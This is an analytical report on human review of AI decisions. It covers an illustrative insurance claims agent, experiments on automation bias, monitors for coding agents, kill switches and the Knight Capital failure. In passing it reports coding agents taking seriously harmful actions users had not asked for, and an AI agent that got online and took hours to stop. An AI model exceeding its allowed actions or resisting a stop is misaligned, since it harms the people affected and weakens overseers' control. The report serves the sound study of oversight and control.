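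Besides the agreement's wording, OpenAI relies on running the model in its own cloud with its own safety systems, and on involving security-cleared staff. These controls give it a way to detect misuse, which Anthropic lacked. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself, which the agreement doesn't provide, although a weapon with a reliable data link could in principle take instructions from the cloud. On 2 March the parties added an explicit ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially bought data, which was one of Amodei's main concerns.

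OpenAI has since published *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which its usage policies now apply to all such customers. OpenAI rules out letting a system decide by itself, or initiate a decision, when the outcome directly affects a particular person's rights, freedom or safety. For the use of force, however, it accepts that a human need not decide on every action if humans make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration, the area and other constraints. Like an investment mandate, this means a person may approve the limits without reviewing each decision to fire. Such a decision would count as fully autonomous under the general rule if no one could override it in time.

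### Where the case stands

The courts have so far disagreed. On 27 August 2026 Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. The final order permanently blocks the measures but leaves the department free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

Anthropic lost a parallel case over a designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department on 25 September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that the department had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson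 dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

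Both cases are about what a client may do to a provider that declines to sell, not whether an AI system should control a weapon without a human. Both sides accept that the department may buy from someone else and that Anthropic may decline to sell. Few private clients could threaten a supplier on this scale, but a services firm that depends on one large insurer may also find it hard to say no.

### What a sound authorisation contains

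Someone with the power to bind the insurer should sign a document that a stranger could use, a year later, to work out what the agent was allowed to do. An email from the insurer's project manager saying "fine by us" isn't adequate. The table lists the document's contents, with an example for the claims agent that assumes the agent runs on Claude and the insurer authorises only payments in full.

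| Item | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System and decision type | Version 3 of the claims agent may pay home insurance claims in full | Approval for "AI" could otherwise stretch to refusals or to another product |
| Limits | No payment above £5,000; refusals, reductions and suspected fraud go to a handler | Limits cap the damage from one error and keep a person on the decisions that hurt claimants most |
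| Evidence relied on | Error rates from a test on past claims, separately for payments and refusals | The insurer can't accept a risk that nobody has measured |
| Controls | Named safeguards, with a person responsible for each | The insurer can check whether they exist and work |
| Liability | The insurer pays the claimant first, then settles with the firm | A claimant shouldn't have to wait while two companies argue |
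| Expiry | Twelve months, or sooner if the model or the insurance policy's terms change | Old test results may not apply to a changed system |
| Revocation | The insurer can withdraw permission at once, and handlers take over | Permission that a client can't withdraw leaves it with a risk it no longer accepts |

The document should also state that the law and the provider's terms override it, and list the provisions that the firm has checked.

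The evidence needs careful reading, because an overall error rate can hide a higher rate among refusals and reductions. In the example, 250 of the claims agent's 7,000 full payments are wrong (about 3.6%), as are 150 of its 3,000 refusals and reductions (5%). An insurer that saw only the overall rate of 4% would slightly overestimate its own risk and underestimate the claimants'. Tests also go out of date when the model changes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the Defense Department and cloud companies evaluated each new Claude model before anyone could use it in operations. The insurer could ask for the same whenever the services firm changes models.

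Limits on an agent should cover its actions as well as its payments. Mayer Brown's *Governance of Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) suggests requiring human approval when an agent makes certain types of decision, could cause irreversible harm or needs to go beyond its assigned work. For the claims agent, that would include reporting a claimant to a fraud database, which could harm them long after the claim is closed. The law firm also recommends documenting these arrangements from the start, because a company that has no records when an incident occurs may look as if it considered the issue only afterwards.

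Even a large liability cap can be used up quickly. Suppose the services firm agrees to cover the insurer's losses from wrong payments, up to £1 million a year. Those losses could reach £200,000 a day, so the cover might last only five days. A better clause would have the insurer bear losses from errors up to the rate found in the test, which it knowingly accepted, and the firm bear losses from any errors above that rate.

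Revocation is the item most likely to fail. If the insurer withdraws its permission on a Friday, handlers have to review 7,000 full payments a day from Monday. This takes about 73 reviewers on top of the 31 who already deal with refusals and reductions. Without them, the queue grows by 7,000 claims a day, and the insurer will be under pressure to restore the permission before anyone has fixed the fault. The firm should agree in advance where the extra reviewers will come from and which claims they will review first.

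## What human review achieves and what a substitute must match

A safeguard compensates for a missing reviewer only if it does about as much good as the reviewer would have done. How much good a reviewer does depends on how many of the system's errors they catch, how many correct decisions they wrongly change, and what else they do for the affected person. In most experiments, people have done poorly on the first two.

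The best-known critique, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. The documents rarely cited evidence that people could perform this oversight, and Green concluded from the research of the time that people mostly couldn't. Much of that research was on older tools, such as risk scores for judges, but newer experiments on AI agents and language models have found similar problems.

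### Errors caught and errors introduced

Let p be the share of decisions the AI gets wrong, d the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct, and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. After review, the error rate is

> p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

The first term is the errors the reviewers missed, and the second is the errors they introduced. Without review the error rate is p, so review reduces errors only if

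> pd > (1 − p)f

The claims agent gets 4% of its 10,000 daily decisions wrong. Suppose handlers catch 30% of its errors and wrongly overturn 1% of its correct decisions. They correct 120 of the 400 errors but introduce 96 new ones, which leaves 376. This net reduction of 24 errors saves £19,200 a day, less than the £25,000 the handlers cost.

If the services firm then improves the agent so that only 1% of its decisions are wrong, review by the same handlers increases the number of errors. They correct 30 of the 100 errors but spoil 99 correct decisions, leaving 169 errors. With these values of d and f, review stops reducing errors once the agent's error rate falls below about 3.2%. A company can therefore introduce review for good reasons and find a few years later that the review makes decisions worse.

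The total also doesn't show who bears the errors. Of the agent's 400 errors, 150 are wrong refusals and reductions, and 250 are payments it shouldn't have made. This example assumes that a handler who overturns a payment refuses or reduces it, and that one who overturns a refusal or reduction pays in full. If handlers review everything, they correct 45 of the 150 wrong refusals and reductions but wrongly overturn about 68 of the 6,750 correct payments. About 173 claimants a day then get less than they are owed, compared with 150 without review.

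If the handlers review only refusals and reductions, the number falls to 105, but the insurer makes about 29 payments that it didn't owe. Anthropic's rule requires review of refusals but not of payments in full, and this result supports the rule more strongly than the savings on staff do.

### How many errors people catch

One large recent measurement of d comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

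To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

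In this experiment, the testers blocked only six commands that the automated check would have allowed. Using both would therefore have caught 943 commands, raising the rate only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer normally would. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets its agent work for longer without interruption. However, its data from real use also favor auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

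Approving a command is a different task from judging a claim for a burnt kitchen, so we don't know whether handlers would do as badly. If they caught only 13.6% of the agent's errors and still overturned 1% of its correct decisions, daily errors would rise from 400 to about 442.

People pay more attention to some requests than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of individual commands. Users may have rejected some plans because of taste rather than errors, but the gap suggests that a firm gets more from its reviewers by asking them about a few substantial decisions than about hundreds of small steps.

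Interviews with users help explain the low catch rates. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let agents do, participants described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue rather than trust in the system.

Reviewers who try harder can still miss defects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their checks but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic tests instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. A claims handler would make the same mistake by confirming that the form is complete and the policy number is valid without opening the photograph of the kitchen.

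### Automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Green distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm, for example when a handler misses a forged invoice that the agent didn't flag. In a commission error, they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, for example when a handler accepts the agent's advice to refuse a claim on the grounds of negligence, although the fire report gives faulty wiring as the cause.

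Experience reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and often wrong, so the size of the effect may differ in a real clinic.

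Training has limits too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

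*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants used the recommendations, although doing so was optional. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measured how much harm bad advice does compared with good advice, but not whether the physicians would have done better without AI.

The design of the reviewer's screen also affects d. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. A firm is likely to get fewer corrections if its handlers can approve a refusal with one click but must fill in a form to overturn it.

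Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors as the AI improves and errors become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) discusses the prevalence effect, which distorts people's judgement when what they are looking for is rare. Reviewers who all see the same low rate of errors also tend to make similar mistakes, so a second reviewer may help less than expected. If the improved claims agent's handlers caught only 15% of its errors instead of 30%, they would leave 184 errors a day rather than 169.

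*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who rarely need to intervene lose the ability to do so well, because they no longer follow what the system is doing. A supervisor who hasn't decided a claim for a year may judge one poorly when an alarm requires them to step in.

A firm can counteract this by adding claims with known errors to the handlers' queue, so that the handlers see errors more often than the agent makes them. If it also adds claims it knows the agent decided correctly, it can estimate d and f. Without such a test, a firm doesn't know what its reviewers achieve, so it can't tell whether another control matches them.

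### Reviewers who know less than the system

Whether a person improves an AI's decisions depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

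Hedges' g expresses a difference in standard deviations, so results on different scales can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

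Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, although vendors often offer both as aids to oversight.

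A trial with physicians, also published in 2024, fits this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those who had the model scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

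These experiments are limited evidence about a claims department. They used older AI systems, and many gave the person and the AI the same information, whereas a real handler can phone the claimant or ask the fire service for its report. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor of how a particular team will perform. But today's models are much stronger, so a reviewer who sees only what the agent saw is less likely to improve on its decision.

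### Overrides that make decisions worse

Reviewers who override the AI may do so in the wrong cases. According to Green, judges in several US jurisdictions frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

A more recent review of AI in the courts, *Man and machine* (2026), reports that judges in the first randomised trial of such a tool followed its recommendations 70% of the time, and that the tool made no measurable difference to outcomes. It also cites research in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar split among lenders. Most of their overrides were no better than random or favoured already advantaged groups, but a few decision-makers were both more accurate and fairer than the model. Nobody yet knows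 how to identify those people in advance.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, one of the main reasons EU law requires such oversight (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers trained AI models to predict how well each person would do. The "generic" models used characteristics including gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out.

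In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring them or lending to them. Some decided alone, and others had recommendations from either a fair model or a generic one. They earned more if the person they chose did well. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

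The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without a model, they had favoured women, but with the generic model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

They also ignored a lot of good advice. Even when the AI rated one candidate well above the other, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. Gaudeul and her colleagues therefore describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The reviewers had a high f in the formula, yet the discriminatory model still shifted their choices.

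The task was artificial, with small sums at stake and little information about each candidate. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they could judge a person's individual circumstances better than an AI, but the experiment gave them little chance to do so. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and that organisations should also monitor outcomes.

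### Where human judgement helped

The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For randomly selected families, they could also look up an algorithm's score from 1 to 20 predicting the child's risk of being placed in foster care.

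Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose social workers had access to the score, even though the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to piece together a family's history and could pay more attention to what had changed. The benefits were concentrated in complex cases, including those where the workers had expressed uncertainty.

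This trial compared social workers who had the algorithm's score with social workers who didn't, so it directly measures the benefit of adding the algorithm, not that of adding people. The agency couldn't legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed. They found that social workers with the score would probably have done better than the algorithm alone and treated disadvantaged families more fairly. That conclusion is less certain than the fall in injuries, but still good evidence that human judgement can improve on an algorithm's decisions.

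Unlike a handler clicking through refusals, the social workers in the trial had information the algorithm lacked, discussed each case as a team and made the decision themselves. A company that wants similar results would have to give its reviewers the original evidence and let them decide each case instead of only asking them to approve the system's decision.

Better warnings can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The warnings probably help, but the plausible range for the effect is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points.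 They worked by showing physicians which advice to distrust, whereas the training in the earlier trial only taught general caution.

A firm can apply the same idea by choosing which cases people see. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

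Suppose the services firm can pick out the 1,000 most doubtful claims each day, and that these contain 200 of the agent's 400 errors. Handlers with the same d and f as before would correct 60 errors and spoil eight correct decisions. That is a net reduction of 52 errors, more than twice the reduction from reviewing all 10,000 claims, at a cost of £2,500 a day instead of £25,000. But nobody would review the claims containing the other 200 errors, because the agent seemed sure about them.

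### Taking the blame

Suppose the insurer discovers that the agent refused 300 valid claims over several days, and that a handler approved each refusal after 11.5 seconds. The services firm could blame the handler, whose name is on all 300. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people can wrongly blame someone who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as Elish puts it in a passage quoted in The Observer's column *Moral crumple zones*. The column's examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in Uber's self-driving car.

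Green adds that oversight policies can encourage this, because they let vendors and agencies shift responsibility onto front-line staff. They also create a false sense of security, which leads organisations to adopt flawed systems they would otherwise have rejected. Anthropic's usage policy allows the same problem, because it makes the reviewer responsible for the result but sets no minimum review time. A company can reduce the risk by holding the manager who sets the handlers' workload responsible for errors the handlers had no time to catch.

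Defenders of human review can reply that error rates don't measure much of its value. Some decisions require ethical judgement about an individual's circumstances, and Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, argues that oversight also serves fairness in the form of accountability and empathy. The EDPS (2025) points to an imbalance of power, since people may not know that a machine has decided about them. People who don't know this are unlikely to contest the decision.

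*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes what an organisation loses when it replaces front-line staff. Employees can use common sense when the rules are unclear and adapt to a customer's situation. An auditor can also ask them why they made a decision, which may be difficult with an automated system that doesn't record its reasons.

These are good reasons to involve a person, but they don't justify a nominal review. A claimant isn't treated with more dignity if the handler never opened the file and can't explain the refusal. These reasons also don't justify reviewing every decision, since someone whose claim was paid in full usually has nothing to contest. They matter most for refusals, particularly those that depend on a judgement about the claimant, such as whether they were negligent.

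### What a reviewer is for

In their article for the IAPP, Dinstein and Kim advise companies to decide what they want from a reviewer before choosing one. If the aim is accuracy, the reviewer must know the subject; if it is legal compliance, they must know the law. A company that wants to replace the reviewer has to be equally clear about what it is replacing. A good reviewer has five functions:

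1. **Catching errors beforehand.** A handler notices that the agent has misread an invoice and corrects the payment before it goes out.
2. **Handling unusual cases.** A handler recognises that the rules don't fit, for example because the claimant had lent the kitchen to a neighbour. HIIG, a German research institute that studied lending decisions, also considers human judgement most important in ambiguous cases.
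3. **Stopping a run of failures.** After the tenth identical refusal in a morning, a handler suspects a fault and has someone halt the agent.
4. **Answering for the decision.** Someone can explain the refusal and accept responsibility for it.
5. **Hearing the person.** The claimant can tell their side to somebody who has the power to change the outcome.

The experiments mostly measured the first function. People did it badly in many of them, so a substitute may well do better. The child protection trial suggests that people are more useful in complex cases, which is closer to the second function. None of the experiments tested how well reviewers answer for decisions or hear people out, so a company can't use the results to justify dropping those functions.

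### Criteria for a substitute

The payment-card standard has the most developed test of whether one control can replace another. SecureTrust's *Compensating Control Requirements for PCI* lists four criteria for a compensating control, which can be adapted to human review as follows.

| Criterion in the card standard | What it would mean for the claims agent |
|---|---|
| Meets the intent and rigour of the original requirement | The controls together cover all five functions, not just the easiest ones |
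| Provides a similar level of defence | Tests show that no more wrong refusals get through than with competent reviewers |
| Goes "above and beyond" other requirements | The firm doesn't count safeguards it already has to have |
| Is commensurate with the additional risk | Controls are stricter for refusals than for small payments, and for 9,616 unreviewed decisions than for 100 |

The first two criteria need a baseline. The fairest one is the review the firm could realistically provide if it gave competent people enough time and the original evidence. Almost any new control would pass a comparison with the firm's own rushed handlers, who may catch very few errors, and none would pass a comparison with a flawless reviewer. The firm has to measure d and f for competent reviewers working under these conditions, for instance by giving a few of them a sample of claims whose correct outcomes it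 knows.

Compass IT Compliance's *PCI DSS Compensating Controls* explains that, under the third criterion, a business can't count a control it is already required to have as a compensating control. If the EU's AI Act requires a company to keep a high-risk system's logs for six months, those logs would therefore not compensate for a missing reviewer. Neither would the bias tests that Wipro's policy already requires.

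The card standard also requires a business to document its constraint first, according to WithPCI's *Appendix C Compensating Controls Worksheet*. A firm relying only on a client's authorisation would have trouble doing this. The PCI Security Standards Council bars assessors from assessing controls they helped to design or implement. By the same logic, the engineers who built the claims agent's kill switch shouldn't certify that it replaces a handler.

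### Matching controls to functions

Each of the usual substitutes covers some of the reviewer's functions.

| Function | Kill switch | Audit log | Post-deployment review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching errors beforehand | Only if an automatic trigger detects the error | No | No, it can only correct them later |
| Handling unusual cases | No, though it can hold a case for a person | No | Only after the decision has taken effect |
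| Stopping a run of failures | Yes, if someone or something notices the run | No, but it can supply the warning signs | Partly, since it may find the pattern late |
| Answering for the decision | No | Partly, by recording what happened and who was in charge | Partly, if the reviewer can explain the decision |
| Hearing the person | No | No | Yes, if the person can reach a reviewer who can change the outcome |

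Even together, the three controls do not fully perform the first two functions. If the agent misreads a single invoice, the error may not trigger an alarm, the log will only record it, and a later review may never select that claim. Until someone finds the error, the claimant goes without the money.

An automated check of each decision can fill part of this gap. In Anthropic's experiment, such a check caught 89% of clearly dangerous commands, far more than people did. A similar check may not catch the same share of wrongly refused claims, so the services firm would have to test its own. The firm should also use different models for the agent and the check, because two copies of one model might misread the same invoice.

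A more accurate agent can also make up for a missing reviewer, at least for the first function. The original agent leaves 376 errors a day with the assumed handlers reviewing its decisions, while an agent with a 1% error rate leaves 100 without any review. On accuracy alone, the firm would do better to spend its money on the agent than on the handlers.

Neither a better agent nor an automated check would help much with claims unlike any it had seen before. The firm still needs handlers for those claims and a way to recognise such claims before the agent decides them.

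## Kill switches, hard limits and safe states

A kill switch halts a system's actions at once. A person can trigger it, or it can act automatically when the system crosses a threshold. Of a good reviewer's five functions, it is best suited to stopping a run of failures, but switching off the model isn't enough by itself. For example, it won't stop 40 payments that the claims agent has already put in the bank's queue.

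### What a working stop involves

If a supervisor at the services firm notices that the agent has started refusing valid claims, they need the authority to stop it without asking anyone, because the director who would have to agree may be asleep. The firm should give someone on every shift that authority. It should also set thresholds at which the agent stops automatically, for times when nobody is watching.

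The stop has to reach every system the agent acts through. The agent has credentials, such as digital keys, for the claims database, the payment system and the service that sends letters. Revoking them cuts the agent off even if a copy is still running somewhere. Someone also has to block the payment and letter queues, or the payments and letters the agent has already produced will keep going out.

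The agent then needs a safe state, a condition it falls back to when stopped that does no harm. For the claims agent, this could mean that open claims wait for a handler and nobody gets a refusal in the meantime. If the agent hasn't decided a claim, a handler can start afresh. If it has decided but the letter hasn't gone out, a handler can check the decision before it does. If the letter has gone out, the firm has to find the claimant and correct the decision, so it needs to know which version of the agent decided each claim.

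The firm should rehearse these procedures, ideally by stopping the real agent on a quiet morning and timing how long payments continue. A drill may reveal that only one engineer knows how to revoke the credentials. The firm also needs rules for restarting, because the pressure to restart grows as unprocessed claims build up. Someone other than the engineer who fixed the fault should test the fix on past claims, and the agent should then restart on a small share of new claims.

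A stop can cover one decision, one function or the whole system. A supervisor who doubts an invoice can hold that payment. If only an agent's claim refusals look wrong, the firm can block those and let the agent keep paying claims. If nobody knows where the fault is, the firm should stop the whole system.

Narrower stops leave claims handlers with less work, so staff are likely to use them sooner. The agent's 10,000 daily claims average seven a minute over 24 hours, but would arrive at 20 a minute if they all came during the working day. At that rate, stopping the whole agent for an hour would leave handlers with 1,200 claims, or 100 hours of work at five minutes each. Stopping only refusals and reductions, normally 30% of decisions, would leave them with 360 claims, or 30 hours of work.

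### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Finance has the longest experience of stopping automated systems that act faster than people can. Its best-documented failure was at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reconstructs the events. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

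In late July 2012 Knight updated the software that sent orders to stock exchanges. The software ran on eight servers, and a technician forgot to update one of them. No second technician checked the work. The forgotten server still contained an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the signal that had once switched that function on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested the function afterward.

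On 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

Senior staff at Knight saw unwanted positions building up as the market opened, but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. The technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In an attempted fix, it removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

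The account where the positions accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected this limit to anything that could stop orders. By the end, Knight had net long positions of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and net short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. If those positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in about a second. The main monitoring screen relied on a person to notice problems, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. One trading group did have automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies if they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

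The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its order doesn't explain why they kept the system connected for so long. They may have been reluctant to disconnect it because it also carried genuine customer orders. They may also have lost track of what each minute cost while they were trying to repair the fault.

Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. A company that adds a stop after an incident makes the same mistake if it designs the stop only for the fault that caused that incident.

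### What the trading rules require

Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 (SEC, 2013). The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The thresholds apply to each customer's combined orders and to the broker's own total. Brokers must also have controls against erroneous orders, including duplicates, the kind of error Knight made.

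The rule therefore relies mainly on limits that act before an order reaches the market. With limited exceptions, the broker must keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control (Federal Register, *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access*, 2010), so it can't just trust its customer or the exchange to reject bad orders. Its chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the failure, but because of a drafting error that nobody noticed, it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

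A limit works only if it is set at the right level. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists unreasonable capital thresholds among the failings FINRA has found. It also criticises brokers that rely on suppliers' controls without understanding how they work, or that let an exchange set their thresholds without their input. The services firm would have the same problem if it relied on its model provider to notice that the claims agent had gone wrong.

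The EU has an explicit kill-switch rule for algorithmic trading in Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). An investment firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. This lets it stop one faulty algorithm without cancelling the firm's other orders.

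The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), says the rule does not require firms to have a single button that cancels all orders of every kind, although ESMA considers an effective kill function essential. A firm must be able to cancel the orders, but several procedures may be as good as one button if staff can carry them out quickly.

Article 12 covers only unexecuted orders. A completed trade is a contract with somebody else, so cancelling Knight's remaining orders would have stopped its positions growing but left it with those it already had. The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have a separate kill function that can cancel a member's orders if, for example, the member asks because it cannot delete them itself for technical reasons. An insurer could get similar protection by keeping its own means of blocking the agent's payments,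 in case the services firm's switch fails.

### Stop rules for AI systems

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Like the rest of Article 14, this requirement doesn't yet apply, and it won't cover home insurance claims when it does.

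The Act doesn't define a safe state or set a maximum time for reaching one. This allows for differences between systems. A tool that ranks CVs, for example, can stop between two applicants. But a provider can also satisfy the wording with a button that stops the model and leaves its queue running. The trading rule is a more useful template because it specifies what the firm must be able to cancel, and where.

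Anthropic has more concrete rules for physical equipment that acts on the output of the company's models without human approval and could, for example, hit someone, give a patient a drug or disable a fire alarm. A qualified person must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. It must also stop or hold a safe state if that person intervenes or if the equipment loses its connection to Anthropic's services.

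The equipment, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output, must enforce limits on speed, force, dose and similar quantities. If a model commands a robot arm to move at twice the safe speed, the arm's controller must block the command, whatever justification the model gives. Instructing the model to respect the limit isn't enough, because the fault or manipulation that caused the unsafe command could also make the model ignore the instruction.

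The services firm can copy these controls for its claims agent. The payment system, rather than the agent, should reject payments above £5,000. If the monitoring software loses contact with the agent, the agent's letters should stay unsent. Otherwise, if that software crashed, the agent would keep working unwatched, and the screen might show no alarms.

American politicians disagree about who should have the power to stop the most advanced AI. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes two bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a dangerous system to be slowed or shut down, while the AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies. Neither bill concerns claims agents, but a client and its supplier also have to decide who can stop the system. The supplier may know the system best but also lose the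 most from stopping it, which is a good reason to give the client a switch as well.

### What a slow stop costs

Suppose a faulty update raises the claims agent's error rate from 4% to 25%. At 20 claims a minute and £800 an error, the agent now costs

> 20 × 0.25 × £800 = £4,000 a minute.

About £640 of that would have been lost anyway at the normal error rate. If nobody notices for 30 minutes, the errors cost £120,000. Taking another 35 seconds to halt the agent adds about £2,300. Halving the time to halt would save less than £1,200, while halving the time to notice would save £60,000.

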